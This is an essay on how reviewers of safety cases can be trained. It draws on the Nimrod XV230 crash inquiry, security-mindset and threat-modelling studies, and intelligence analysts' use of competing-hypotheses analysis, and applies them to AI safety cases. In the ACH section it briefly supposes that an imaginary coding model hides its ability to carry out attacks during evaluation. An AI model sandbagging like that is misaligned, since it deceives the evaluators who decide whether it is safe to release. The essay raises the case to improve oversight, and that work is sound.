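BAE Systems did notice that the duct could start a fire. It listed the danger as Hazard H73, and Haddon-Cave's executive summary, reposted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, traces what happened next:

1. BAE Systems did not assess H73 properly. It left the hazard "Open", meaning unresolved, and "Unclassified", meaning without a risk grade. It left 40% of all the hazards open and 30% unclassified. (The two groups overlap, as H73 was in both.)
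2. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had finished the job. It deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left open or unclassified.
3. QinetiQ sent a badly briefed representative to the critical meeting. It later signed off the work without having read any of BAE Systems' reports.
4. The project team, which had put a relatively junior person in charge of the task, did not read the reports carefully either. It accepted the work.
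5. The project team then graded the outstanding hazards itself, on what Haddon-Cave considered a plainly inadequate basis. It graded H73 "Tolerable".

A reviewer could have caught the problem at each of the last three steps. Anyone who read the reports would have seen that a catastrophic fire hazard was still open. Anyone at the meetings could have asked how many hazards remained open and which could destroy the aircraft, and BAE Systems would have had to give the number or lie about it. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* quotes Haddon-Cave's regret that the ministry and QinetiQ "did not ask some intelligent questions". Whoever checked the "Tolerable" grade could have asked what evidence supported it.

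It isn't clear exactly when H73 received a grade. George Baber, who led the project team, told the inquest that a meeting in August 2004 had rated an explosion in the dry bay "improbable", and admitted that the rating should have been higher. His evidence appears in a news report copied into a forum thread, *Nimrod crash in Afghanistan Tech/Info/Discussion (NOT condolences)*. That evidence is hard to reconcile with Haddon-Cave's account that BAE Systems handed the hazard over ungraded.

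The safety case also contained false statements about the part of the aircraft where the fire started. The Military Aviation Authority lists several. The last column suggests how a reviewer might have exposed each one.

| Statement in the safety case | The actual aircraft | A check that would have exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protects the zone | The zone had neither | Look at the drawings or inside the bay |
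| The hot duct is in use only while the engines start | Crews routinely used it throughout the flight | Ask a crew member |
| Insulation keeps the surface of the ducting cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, some parts had none, and some of it was in poor condition | Inspect the ducting |
| A fuel coupling will leak once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked about 30 times a year in 1988 and once a fortnight by 2006 | Count the leaks in the maintenance records |

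A reviewer could have found the calibration error in the leak estimate with a little arithmetic. The manufacturers built 49 Nimrods, according to SPE, a society of petroleum engineers. If all 49 had flown day and night for a year, they would have logged about 430,000 hours. At one leak per million hours for each aircraft, they would have had about one leak every two years. The real fleet flew far less and had 30 leaks in a single year. Perhaps the rate was meant for each coupling, which would narrow the gap, but a reviewer would still have had to ask whether it was.

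Haddon-Cave knew which hazard had killed people, whereas a reviewer in 2004 would have seen H73 among many other open items. Nobody has published a count of how many of those items were equally alarming, or a comparison with the safety cases of aircraft that never crashed, which may have contained just as many open hazards. But the false claim that the bay had a fire suppression system is hard to excuse, even allowing for hindsight.

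### "Safe anyway"

Haddon-Cave thought that everyone involved had fatally undermined the process by assuming that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. They treated the safety case as paperwork to record what they already believed.

A long record without a particular accident is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If a fleet has a steady risk of catastrophic fire, averaging one every 30 years, it has about a 37% chance of going 30 years without one. Even a fleet that averages one every ten years has about a 5% chance. At the usual 95% confidence level, 30 years without a fire therefore rule out only rates higher than about one every ten years.

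The relevant record was also shorter than it looked. The permanent refuelling equipment dated from about 1989, so by 2004 the fleet had flown with it for only 15 years. That record would rule out only rates higher than about one in five years. The risk was probably not steady either, because the aircraft were ageing and the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq had increased the demands on them.

The fleet had already lost aircraft, including one that the crew ditched after a fire they could not put out. Maintainers knew about the fuel leaks. In November 2004, during work on the safety case, a duct from the cooling pack ruptured on another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave said this should have been a "wake up call". Sociologists call the underlying habit the normalisation of deviance, in which people who see a fault many times without disaster come to regard it as normal. According to Aerossurance, they may even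 treat the repeated faults as proof that the system is robust.

Reviewers of AI systems face the same temptation to infer safety from past use, but with much shorter records, because developers replace their models far more often than an air force replaces its aircraft. METR, for example, took some comfort from a few weeks of public use of Claude Opus 4.6.

### Lack of skill, or lack of time and motive

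Haddon-Cave also blamed the pressure the ministry was under. His chapter *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)* describes how the ministry's logistics organisation had to cut its costs by 20% in five years while going through repeated reorganisations. The Review calls the scope of Baber's job "awesome", and Baber said he felt "abandoned" when the ministry removed a tier of senior officers above him. Haddon-Cave concluded that the pressure partly explained the failures of Baber and a colleague but did not excuse them.

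People who raised doubts got little encouragement. In 1998 an official airworthiness team warned that the Nimrod force was trying to do as much as before with far fewer people and fewer serviceable aircraft. In the notes of a meeting about the team's report, such concerns were dismissed as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment lacking substantive evidence and focus".

The reviewers may have missed the hazard because they didn't know how to examine a safety case, or they may have known how but had no time, or nothing to gain from finding a problem. A course might have helped in the first case, but in the second they could have taken it and signed anyway.

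The evidence on the sign-off suggests that time and motive explain the failure better than a lack of training, since anyone can read a report or notice the word "Open". Budget cuts at the ministry don't explain QinetiQ's conduct well, though, because QinetiQ was a separate company whose main duty was to check. Haddon-Cave called its approach "lax and compliant" and said it had never clarified its role. He also observed that safety cases in general tend to support the conclusion the customer or designer wants. (Financial auditors work under a similar pressure, which a later section discusses.) Aerossurance, an aviation consultancy, is more doubtful about one part of the explanation, because it thinks the Review did not properly justify its emphasis on "business" principles when it compared the crash with the loss of the space shuttle Columbia.

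Lack of skill probably mattered more in the content of the case. BAE Systems' work was full of factual and analytical errors, which the project team missed because it did not know enough or did not look hard enough. The Military Aviation Authority repeats a warning from Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York, that organisations recognise the skill of writing a safety case but often overlook the skill of criticising one. A witness at an earlier inquiry, into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, had said that safety auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case was adequate. He was unsure whether the auditors lacked skill or believed they were only wanted to check compliance.

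Training could therefore have changed some of what went wrong with the Nimrod. It could have taught reviewers to compare a document with the real aircraft, to ask about unresolved hazards first, and to distrust a long record of success. It might also have weakened the belief that the aircraft was safe, although three organisations shared that belief and found it convenient. It could not have given the project team more time, and it would have done little about reports that nobody opened. A rule that nobody may sign while a potentially catastrophic hazard remains open would probably have helped more than training, provided that someone outside the project team enforced it. Otherwise the team's grading of H73 as "Tolerable" could have satisfied the rule.

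### Should reviewers try to show that the system is unsafe?

Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies system safety, thinks the problem starts with the aim of a safety case. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she argued that people who set out to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and read ambiguous evidence in its favour. Engineers already try to build safe systems and satisfy themselves that they have succeeded, so in her view safety specialists add something by trying to show that the system is unsafe. Barrett's team adopted the same principle when it reviewed DeepMind's case.

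Haddon-Cave came close to agreeing when he complained that safety cases were "self-fulfilling prophesies" that argued a platform was safe instead of examining what might make it unsafe. He also recommended renaming them "Risk Cases" to remind people that their purpose was to manage risk, not to assume safety.

The Nimrod case supports Leveson only in part. Nobody who wrote the safety case identified the route by which overflowing fuel could reach the dry bay, although crews had already seen fuel escape from the valve during refuelling and get back in through joints further aft. A team looking for ways to destroy the aircraft might well have found that route. But BAE Systems had already identified the hot duct as a fire hazard, and dealing with the duct could have prevented the fire wherever the fuel came from. The assessment of H73 was already on the list, and somebody needed to finish it.

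Defenders of safety cases reply that the Nimrod case shows a good method done badly. Feakins and colleagues describe "paper safety" as the result of preparing safety cases incorrectly. Haddon-Cave himself told the nuclear engineers that safety cases were "invaluable" if properly used. The defenders have a point, because BAE Systems and the ministry wrote the Nimrod safety case more than 30 years after the first aircraft entered service, too late to influence the original design. Kelly and his York colleague John McDermid warned against trying to reconstruct the safety case that should have been written during development. However, developers also start many AI safety cases late.

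The reply is also unconvincing if it can be used to excuse every failure. A method that organisations often misuse may be a poor choice even if it works well when experts use it, and misuse seems to be common. The Ladbroke Grove inquiry had already heard that safety cases were bureaucratic, that companies left outside consultants to write them and that auditors checked only the process. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which has reviewed many safety cases, found some that made assertions instead of arguments and some that missed major hazards. Neither the inquiry nor the Executive counted how often this happened, so the rate of misuse is unknown.

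The ministry chose to repair the safety case method. In a statement headed *Nimrod Review*, Haddon-Cave (2009) welcomed the ministry's acceptance of 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases. The name "Risk Cases" did not last, and Feakins and colleagues report that the ministry reviewed and rejected the idea. Years after the reforms, the Military Aviation Authority still found in its own audits that people in military aviation had a poor understanding of how to develop and use a sound safety case.

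There is much better evidence that industries use safety cases than that safety cases prevent accidents. Feakins and colleagues cite a 2014 figure that three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in a popular diagram notation, and they point out that proposals for AI safety cases rely on this kind of precedent. A fair test would compare accident rates in similar organisations with and without safety cases. In civil aviation, manufacturers, maintenance firms and airlines each argue for the safety of their own part, and nobody owns a single overall case. But comparing accident rates in civil and military aviation would reveal little about the effect of safety cases, because airlines fly in stable, well-understood conditions and air forces often do not. Leveson's alternative also needs to be tested, on both sound and flawed safety cases.

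## Courses and exercises that teach people to think like attackers

Leveson wants safety specialists to look for ways a system could fail, and teachers of computer security have long tried to teach their students a similar habit. These teachers disagree about whether it can be taught and whether it is one habit or several. Researchers have watched students attack each other's programs, surveyed office workers after an hour of guided hacking, and counted the threats that newly trained teams found and missed. None of these studies compared people who had taken a course with similar people who had not.

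### One mindset or several

Schneier thinks it is far easier to teach somebody cryptography, or even safecracking, than to teach the security mindset. A textbook can explain how a cipher works more easily than it can teach a reader to notice a weakness like the one at the car dealership, and people can't apply their expertise to a problem they haven't noticed.

Yet Schneier also praised a University of Washington course in which Tadayoshi Kohno was trying to teach the mindset. Kohno's students posted security reviews of everyday things, including smart pill boxes, traffic lights and safe deposit boxes, on a shared blog. The posts are good examples, but they can't show what the students would have noticed before the course or how many of their worries were sound. Schneier's two opinions are compatible if the mindset is hard to instil but easy to practise. He said that anyone can exercise it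 by asking a few questions, and one of them suits a reviewer well: if the person who wrote this article were unscrupulous, what could they have done?

Arne Padmos argued in 2018 that there is little evidence for a single attitude that lets people think like attackers. Padmos instead proposed several attitudes, each linked to a role in developing a system. For example, a tester might need to enjoy breaking things, while a designer might need the patience to remove whatever assumption the tester exploited. The practical case for this view is that teachers who hold it would test each attitude, whereas teachers who believe in a single mindset may train students to attack and assume they can also design and evaluate.

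*The security mindset* (Schoenmakers, Greene and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 21 cybersecurity professionals and describes three connected aspects of the mindset: monitoring for anomalies, investigating them to find flaws, and evaluating how much those flaws matter in a larger context. The aspects develop in different ways, which suggests that a single exercise won't teach them all. Evaluating is probably what a reviewer of safety cases needs most, and a course built around clever attacks could easily neglect it. Some of the professionals also mentioned strain on their mental health, their relations with colleagues and their personal lives. All 21 strongly believed that they had the mindset, so we can't tell from the interviews which of their habits less capable colleagues share.

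If the mindset were a single trait, people good at one security task should also be good at others. One university class provides a partial test of this.

### Students who defended and then attacked

*Can the Security Mindset Make Students Better Testers?* (Hooshangi, Weiss and Cappos, 2015) studied 75 students on an introductory security course at New York University. Each student had a week to write a defence, a program that let users read, overwrite or add to a file only if they had the right permission. The students then received everyone's defences and had another week to write attack programs to get past them. The researchers ran all 325 attacks against each of the 61 working defences, for a total of 19,825 trials.

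The weakest attacker broke 23% of the defences and the strongest 92%. The most powerful attacks exploited an assumption that many defenders did not know they had made. Some defenders' programs worked properly only if one file was open at a time, so an attacker could break them by opening several. Devising such an attack is close to the deeper skill that Yudkowsky described, because the attacker has to find an unstated assumption and ask what happens when it is false.

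Students who wrote strong defences also wrote strong attacks, but strong attackers did not reliably write strong defences. This is some evidence against a single trait behind both skills, and against the hope that practice in attacking will make people better at everything else. The pattern could also arise because good programmers do well at both tasks and defending is harder, since one missed gap is enough for an attack to succeed. Hooshangi and colleagues suggested that teachers might do better to emphasise defence, but accepted that their results do not prove causation.

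The study measured what students could do rather than how they felt about it, and it checked for false alarms by also running the attacks on the instructor's own defence. The researchers inspected every attack that appeared to succeed against that defence, found that none really had, and discarded those attacks. Of the 444 attack files that students submitted, 325 were usable. Reviewers could be tested in a similar way by including a sound safety case among the practice cases and seeing who wrongly claims to have broken it.

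However, the researchers did not test the students before the course and had no comparison group. They hoped to study transfer in later work, by finding out whether writing one defence helps a student write a very different one.

### What students notice without a course

People already think like attackers to some extent before they are taught to. In *Do CS Undergraduates Show Evidence of a Security Mindset without Formal Coursework?*, Jensen, Berland and Chatterjee (2025) observed 15 computer science undergraduates, only two of whom had taken a security-related course. Each student spent an hour thinking aloud while improving a simple adventure game. The game gave players a passcode that let them resume where they had stopped, and the students had to prevent players from using it to cheat.

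Thirteen of the 15 students showed some awareness of threats. Seven found that the game would restore a player's health to any number the player typed in, even one above the maximum. The standard was low, because the researchers looked for any sign of security thinking and deliberately ignored how good a defence was. Three students disguised the passcode by shifting each character a fixed number of places, which is very easy to undo.

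The instructions said that players would try to cheat, but nine of the 15 did not describe the task as a security task. One was confident that nobody would be crazy enough to start a million saved games. The six who did describe it that way showed, on average, more signs of both threat awareness and secure design.

Since the students received no training, the study can't show whether courses work. An instructor who tested these students only at the end of a term could credit the course with what they already knew, so evaluating a course requires a comparison group or a test beforehand. Part of the benefit of a security course may come from telling people to look for attacks. Reviewers of safety cases already know to do that, so they might gain less than these students would.

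### An hour as a hacker

Dalgaard, Janssen and colleagues (2023), in *Security Awareness Training Through Experiencing the Adversarial Mindset*, let 34 office workers without an IT background break into a fictional company. The participants followed a step-by-step guide and used real hacking tools. They got into an outdated application, found old passwords there, and worked out a current password from the pattern in the old ones. The median participant finished in 54 minutes, including surveys before and after the exercise.

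In surveys with scales from 1 to 7, the participants' intention to follow their employer's security policy rose from 6.13 to 6.44, and their belief that precautions work rose from 5.67 to 6.01. Their estimate of how probable a security breach was rose much more, from 5.07 to 6.23. Nobody compared these estimates with how often breaches occur, so the rise may reflect better calibration or only alarm.

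The researchers wanted to motivate people, and the training may well do so for a while. But all the results are self-reports from the end of the session, and there was no control group. The researchers called for one, and for measures of real behaviour. The participants also followed instructions throughout, so the study is no evidence that they could find a weakness on their own, in a network or in an argument.

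### Two hours of training for New York City's defenders

Threat modelling is a structured procedure for working out how a system could be harmed and choosing defences. Stevens, Votipka and colleagues taught it to 25 staff of New York City Cyber Command, which protects the city government's computers (*The Battle for New York*, 2018). None had used such a method in their work before. In a one-hour class, they practised on the Galactic Empire from *Star Wars* and on an imaginary online shop. Each then spent an hour with a researcher applying the method to their own job.

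The method, called Center of Gravity, comes from military strategy. The analyst

1. states the objective and finds the asset on which everything else depends,
2. lists what that asset must do, and what it needs in order to do it,
3. asks what would make each of those needs fail, and who or what could cause the failure,
4. writes a plan to prevent it.

A reviewer could treat a safety case's top-level claim in much the same way, by finding the evidence that most of the argument depends on and asking what would make it fail.

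The staff proposed 147 defences. By their own estimate, 33% were new, 31% improved on existing measures, and the city already had the rest. Two senior leaders judged that 24 of the 25 plans would address the threats they named, though only 16 were detailed enough to carry out. Both leaders rejected an entry the researchers had added from a made-up participant, which suggests they were paying attention. Thirty days later, 20 of the 25 said they regularly used ideas from the training. They averaged 78% on four questions about the method, up from 69% just after learning it, though only 13 could pick out a "critical capability", one of its basic terms, from three options.

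The defences the city had adopted were still in place after 120 days. A second login step had stopped intruders from taking over five privileged accounts. The organisation had detected and dealt with 541 intrusion attempts using 1,331 new sensors on previously unmonitored computers. Outside security researchers, invited to attack one of the city's web services for 24 hours, had found three unknown vulnerabilities.

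These are the only real-world results from any of the courses described here, and they are impressive for two hours of teaching. It is less clear whether they show a change in how people think. Stevens and colleagues had no comparison group. A second login step is standard advice, and sensors on unmonitored computers would have detected intrusions no matter who suggested installing them. The training may have helped the staff see gaps, or it may have given them two uninterrupted hours and a receptive boss, so that they could report gaps they already knew about. Both explanations have some support. Twelve participants said they had understood something they had never considered before, while seven said the method only rearranged familiar ideas.

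An organisation that wants better defences need not care which explanation is right, but the answer matters more for training outside reviewers, who cannot order anyone to install sensors. The researchers last asked the staff about their own use of the method at 30 days, so the later results are evidence that the defences lasted. They don't show whether the staff kept using the method. The staff's move from *Star Wars* to their own work was a modest sign of transfer, but a researcher sat with each of them and repeated their ideas back to them. Nobody counted the threats the staff missed or the false ones they named.

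### Counting missed threats and false ones

Experiments on STRIDE, a threat-modelling method from Microsoft, come closer to measuring skill. STRIDE stands for six categories of threat: spoofing (pretending to be someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying that one did something), information disclosure, denial of service, and elevation of privilege (gaining rights one should not have). The analyst draws a diagram of how data moves through a system, then searches the diagram for threats in the relevant categories. In one version the analyst checks each component separately, and in another each interaction between components.

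In *Two architectural threat analysis techniques compared*, Tuma and Scandariato (2018) tested the two versions on 110 master's students in 27 teams. The teams had four hours of lectures, then a four-hour session to analyse a home-monitoring system. The researchers drew up an answer key for each team's diagram, so they could count missed threats as well as correct and false ones. In *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*, Mbaka and Tuma (2022) repeated the comparison with 45 students, mostly in pairs, who watched training videos and then worked for about two hours. Mbaka and Tuma did not count missed threats.

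| Average per team | Correct threats | False threats | Missed threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuma and Scandariato, by component | 14.3 | 14.2 | 8.8 |
| Tuma and Scandariato, by interaction | 11.6 | 15.0 | 11.8 |
| Mbaka and Tuma, by component | 5.3 | 11.3 | Not counted |
| Mbaka and Tuma, by interaction | 5.9 | 9.5 | Not counted |

In the 2018 experiment, teams that worked by component found 62% of the threats on the answer key, and teams that worked by interaction found 49%. If the two versions were equally good, a gap this large would appear by chance about 3% of the time. This is only modest evidence, because the other two of the three main outcomes showed no significant difference. The replication did not count missed threats, so it could not test this result. On the measures it used, the teams that worked by interaction did slightly better, though not significantly. The choice between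 the versions probably matters little.

After several hours of teaching and practice, a typical team in the larger experiment missed between a third and a half of the threats, and about half of the threats it reported were wrong. The pairs in the replication reported more false threats than correct ones. Some of this was carelessness. One pair reported 63 false threats, and at least one pair in each group left out descriptions that the instructions required. But the other 11 pairs that worked by component still averaged about 6.5 false threats and 5.2 correct ones. Two of the 22 pairs found no correct threats.

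Mbaka and Tuma decided not to grade students on how well they did, because students who want a high mark tend to list more threats, many of them false. Trainers who score reviewers by the number of doubts they raise should likewise expect more doubts, many of them unfounded.

In both experiments the students found few cases of repudiation or elevation of privilege, even though the method prompted them to look for these threats. Shared gaps like this limit what an organisation can gain by adding reviewers. Two reviewers who each find half the threats will together find three-quarters if their misses are unrelated, but fewer if they took the same course and miss the same kinds of threat.

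Both experiments compared one version of STRIDE with another, so they cannot show that people using either version do better than untrained people with no method. *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, by Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, also counted valid, false and overlooked threats, in the work of 57 master's students, but it had no second method for comparison. The answer keys came from the researchers, so a threat that nobody thought of would not have counted as overlooked.

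The counts also cannot fully distinguish perceptiveness from suspicion. Calculating a false alarm rate would require knowing how many harmless possibilities the team considered and rightly left out, which nobody can count. Practice safety cases would avoid this problem if reviewers judged a fixed set of claims, some sound and some flawed.

Other methods produce different kinds of error. In *Inspection Guidelines to Identify Security Design Flaws* (2019), six participants used guidelines to look for known types of design flaw. About 93% of the flaws they reported were real, but they found only half of those present. A narrow checklist may therefore prevent false alarms but still leave reviewers missing many flaws.

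The order of work may also matter. Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues (2019) observed industrial experts using two techniques, one that considers risk at the start and one that leaves it to the end. Those who started with risk found twice as many high-priority threats and discussed in detail whether attacks were feasible. The others found more medium- and low-priority threats and finished early. A simple count of threats would have hidden the advantage of starting with risk, yet one grave flaw can matter more to a reviewer than a dozen minor ones. This was a case study, so the difference may be partly due to the particular teams.

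### From software to a written argument

Some of these exercises should carry over to safety cases. Threat modellers start by drawing the system, which also helped Barrett's team see how much DeepMind had left untested. The students who broke their classmates' programs by opening several files were looking for unstated assumptions, and safety cases contain many of them.

The feedback that students get in security exercises is harder to reproduce in safety case review. A student who attacks a program finds out at once whether the attack worked and can try again, but a reviewer of safety cases rarely finds out whether a criticism was right.

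Another difference is knowledge of the system. New York's defenders had an average of 14.7 years of experience and were analysing their own workplace. Stevens and colleagues found no significant advantage for the more experienced defenders, which seems to conflict with the link Barrett's team saw between its members' experience and the doubts they noticed. But there were only 25 defenders, and their leaders rated nearly all the plans as accurate, so there was little room for experience to show an effect. An outside reviewer with two hours of training and no knowledge of language models could do much worse.

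The largest gap is that nearly all these exercises ask people to produce threats, whereas a reviewer receives an argument that already lists some and has to decide whether the author has dealt with them. *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models for security threat validation* (2024), a plan for an experiment on that kind of judgment, reports that none of the earlier experiments it reviewed had examined how to help people make that judgment. The Nimrod's reviewers needed that help, since a course in listing more hazards would not have made them look properly at H73.

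## Intelligence analysts trained in structured techniques

Reviewing a safety case is more like intelligence analysis than like attacking a classmate's program. Analysts receive incomplete and sometimes misleading evidence, and have to say which explanation it supports and how sure they are. For about twenty years, Western intelligence services have taught them structured analytic techniques, which are step-by-step procedures meant to make reasoning explicit and less biased. None of the security courses had comparison groups, but several experiments testing one of the best-known techniques, Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), did.

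### After 11 September and Iraq

Richards Heuer, the CIA analyst who devised ACH, and others first offered structured techniques as optional aids. Official reviews then partly blamed intelligence failures for the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Some of the evidence behind the invasion came from an informant code-named Curveball, who fabricated his account of working on Iraqi biological weapons (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020, *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*). In 2004 Congress made structured techniques compulsory in American intelligence work. According to Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, most training programmes then adopted them, and Britain and other Western countries made similar reforms.

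Intelligence services knew that their main product was human judgment, which is prone to bias and error, as Mandel and Tetlock (2018) note in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in Intelligence*. But the services adopted most of the techniques without testing them, because the techniques looked sensible. A 2009 American government handbook described ACH as highly effective with large amounts of data but cited no evidence. Mandel and Tetlock had worked for years with specialists in tradecraft, the methods and standards that intelligence services teach their analysts. They repeatedly encountered a "nothing to lose" attitude, the belief that a structured technique might not help but could hardly hurt.

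### How ACH works

Heuer designed ACH to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes and to give it extra weight. The procedure has eight steps:

1. List every possible explanation, or hypothesis, ideally so that exactly one of them must be true.
2. List the significant evidence.
3. Draw a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence. Go along each row and rate how consistent the evidence is with each hypothesis, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to +2 (highly consistent).
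4. Remove evidence that does not help to tell the hypotheses apart.
5. Add up the negative ratings in each column. The hypothesis with the least evidence against it ranks as the most likely.
6. Check whether the conclusion would change if a few critical pieces of evidence meant something else.
7. Report the conclusions.
8. Name future events that would support or undermine them.

The first four steps would suit a reviewer of the safety case for Heron, the imaginary coding model. One hypothesis is that Heron cannot carry out the two hardest stages of an attack, and another is that it can but is hiding this. A reviewer who fills in the row for the 200 simulated attacks will see that Heron's failures fit both hypotheses about equally well, and so cannot use them to tell which is true.

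The fifth step is much harder to defend, because it ignores all the evidence in favour of a hypothesis. Mandel and colleagues illustrate this with two sets of ratings:

| Evidence | Hypothesis A | Hypothesis B |
|---|---|---|
| First item | +2 | 0 |
| Second item | +2 | 0 |
| Third item | +2 | +1 |
| Fourth item | +2 | 0 |
| Fifth item | −2 | −1 |
| Sum of negative ratings | −2 | −1 |

ACH ranks B as more likely, even though four of the five items strongly support A and almost nothing supports B. Suppose ratings of +2, +1, 0, −1 and −2 mean that the evidence had a 90%, 70%, 50%, 30% and 10% chance, respectively, of turning up if the hypothesis were true. If the items are independent, the chance of seeing all five is 0.9⁴ × 0.1, or about 6.6%, under A, and 0.5³ × 0.7 × 0.3, or about 2.6%, under B. On these assumptions, the evidence favours A by about 2.5 to 1, contrary to the ACH ranking.

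The rule may come from a misreading of Karl Popper, the philosopher who argued that science advances by refuting theories. A single black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, but no number of white swans can prove it. Intelligence analysts, however, mostly deal with particular claims, such as that Iran is developing a nuclear weapon, and one contrary report seldom refutes a claim like that. Some claims in safety cases are more like the one about swans. For instance, one good counterexample could refute DeepMind's claim about people under ordinary oversight. Searching for disproof makes sense with such claims, but it doesn't follow that a reviewer should add up weak doubts and ignore all the supporting evidence.

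ACH also leaves "consistent" undefined, so analysts who agree about the evidence can rank the hypotheses differently. Suppose three analysts agree that five items count mildly against A and that three items count somewhat more strongly against B. All three rate each item against A as −1, for a total of −5. The first analyst rates each item against B as −2, for a total of −6, and so ranks A as more likely. The second rates two of them as −2 and one as −1, and gets a tie. The third reserves −2 for extreme cases, so B totals only −3 and ranks as more likely.

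### Fifty British analysts and four tribes

Mandel and colleagues tested the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) on 50 British intelligence analysts, who had an average of 14 months' experience. Half were randomly assigned to take their organisation's half-day ACH course and then use the technique on a test problem. The other half tackled the problem however they liked and took the course afterwards. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, then examined what the same analysts had written while working.

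The analysts had to judge which of four tribes a captured man belonged to. The tribes were the Acanda (5% of an invented region's population), Bango (20%), Conda (30%) and Dengo (45%). The analysts also received 12 facts about the man and the percentage of each tribe that shared each trait. For instance, he spoke Zimban, as did 75% of the Conda but only 25% of the Dengo.

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence, gives the answer. The calculation multiplies each tribe's share of the population, known as its base rate, by the proportions of the tribe that match the man on each of the twelve traits, then scales the four results to add up to 100%. The man is most likely to be Conda (46%), followed by Dengo (31%), Bango (15%) and Acanda (8%). This assumes that the traits are independent of one another within each tribe, which the problem did not state,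 though the researchers found no sign that any analyst had assumed otherwise.

Without the base rates, the same calculation puts the Acanda first, at 36%, and the Conda second, at 33%. So an analyst who looked only at the man's traits would tend to choose the Acanda, the smallest tribe in the region.

| | Trained in ACH | Not yet trained |
|---|---|---|
| Mean error in the four probabilities | 0.26 | 0.21 |
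| Average total of the four probabilities (should be 100%) | 177% | 154% |
| Chose the right tribe as most likely | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Used the base rates | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Correlation between rated and real usefulness of the evidence | 0.68 | 0.17 |
| Checked whether a changed assumption would alter the conclusion | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |

The mean error is the average gap between an analyst's probability and the Bayesian one. The trained group did slightly worse, but the difference was not statistically significant. Someone who ignored all the evidence and answered 25% for every tribe would have had a mean error of about 0.14, lower than either group's average.

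Much of the error came from probabilities that added up to far more than 100%. When the researchers asked how likely the man was to be from a friendly tribe and how likely from a hostile one, the two answers added up to about 100%. When they asked about each of the two friendly and two hostile tribes separately, the total was much higher. Psychologists call this the unpacking effect. Reviewers could easily make the same mistake by listing the ways a release might go wrong and giving each a plausible-sounding probability, without checking what the list implies about the overall chance of something going wrong.

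The training clearly improved the analysts' ability to recognise useful evidence. The researchers calculated how much each trait would help somebody to pick the right tribe, and the trained analysts' ratings of usefulness matched these figures far better than the untrained analysts' ratings did. Filling in the table row by row probably made the trained analysts compare the tribes on each trait. Yet recognising useful evidence did not improve their answers. Untrained analysts who were better at it also made smaller errors, but among the trained analysts there was almost no such link. Mandel and colleagues suspect that the crude scoring in the fifth step partly explains this, though they had not predicted the result and want someone to replicate it.

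This is good news for anyone designing a course for reviewers, because much of a reviewer's job is recognising which evidence distinguishes a safe system from a dangerous one. A trainer could keep the table and drop the scoring rule. The trial wasn't designed to test that version, but most of the trained analysts used something close to it. Dhami and colleagues found that only 5 of the 25 followed the instruction to count only the evidence against each tribe, while 19 counted the evidence on both sides. The trial therefore measured the effect of teaching ACH and telling people to use it, which an employer can control, rather than the effect of following it exactly.

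Mandel and colleagues concluded that ACH can make intelligence assessments worse. Their evidence for harm is weaker than their evidence against a large benefit. The gaps in mean error and in the total of the probabilities could be due to chance. The gap in the use of base rates is much too large for that, and the obvious explanation is that ACH has no step at which an analyst would use them.

### Other experiments on ACH

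An earlier experiment used a problem more like real analysis. Cheikes, Brown and colleagues (2004), in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, asked 24 employees of a research company to judge what caused an explosion on the battleship USS *Iowa* in 1989. (Lehner and colleagues published the experiment in a journal in 2008.) The participants read 60 pieces of evidence, including conflicting expert testimony, in four rounds. The evidence in the first two rounds favoured two of the three explanations, a crewman's mistake and sabotage. By the end, the researchers judged that the evidence best supported the third, a spark caused by friction.

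Cheikes and colleagues measured confirmation bias by checking whether people who already favoured an explanation gave higher ratings to the next round of evidence for it. Among participants who had never worked as analysts, the correlation between belief and later ratings was 0.77 without ACH and 0.19 with it. Among former and current analysts it was 0.18 without ACH and 0.30 with it, a difference that could easily be chance. So ACH seemed to help beginners, and the professionals had less bias to remove. But each figure comes from a group of five to seven people. The ACH users also rated each item as they read it, while the others rated all 60 at the end, so the groups differed in more than the technique.

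ACH didn't make either kind of participant more willing to abandon a first impression. After the fourth round, people with and without ACH still thought, on average, that the crewman's mistake was the most likely cause. Nobody has conclusively established why the gun exploded, so the experiment could not show who was right.

Later experiments also found no clear benefit from ACH. Karvetski and Mandel report that Martha Whitesmith tested it on an intelligence scenario and found that it reduced neither confirmation bias nor the influence of the order in which evidence arrived. Maegherman and colleagues (2020) tested it on 191 law students who were investigating a suspect. Students trained in ACH and students who had only read about cognitive bias both looked mainly for evidence that might clear the suspect, and the two groups gave similar estimates of guilt. Only about a third of the ACH group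 said they had used the table.

Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin found that people using ACH tended to count two pieces of evidence in full even when they were perfectly correlated, so the second added nothing. Making the overlap more obvious made the double counting worse. This fault matters particularly for safety cases. An ACH table would have given a separate row to each of DeepMind's nine near-identical tests of situational awareness, for example.

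By 2024, six experiments had compared people who used ACH with people who did not. Together, they show little or no overall benefit, though parts of the procedure may help. Mandel is an author of three of the six, so the results are not fully independent, but the other three teams did not find a general improvement either.

Analysts may also need ACH less than Heuer supposed. When 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets judged similar problems without being told to use it, 66% weighed the evidence for and against each hypothesis, and only 19% relied on supporting evidence alone. Nine people relied only on evidence against, as ACH recommends, and only three of them changed their conclusion when the credibility of the evidence changed, compared with nearly all of those who weighed both sides.

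### What defenders of the technique can say

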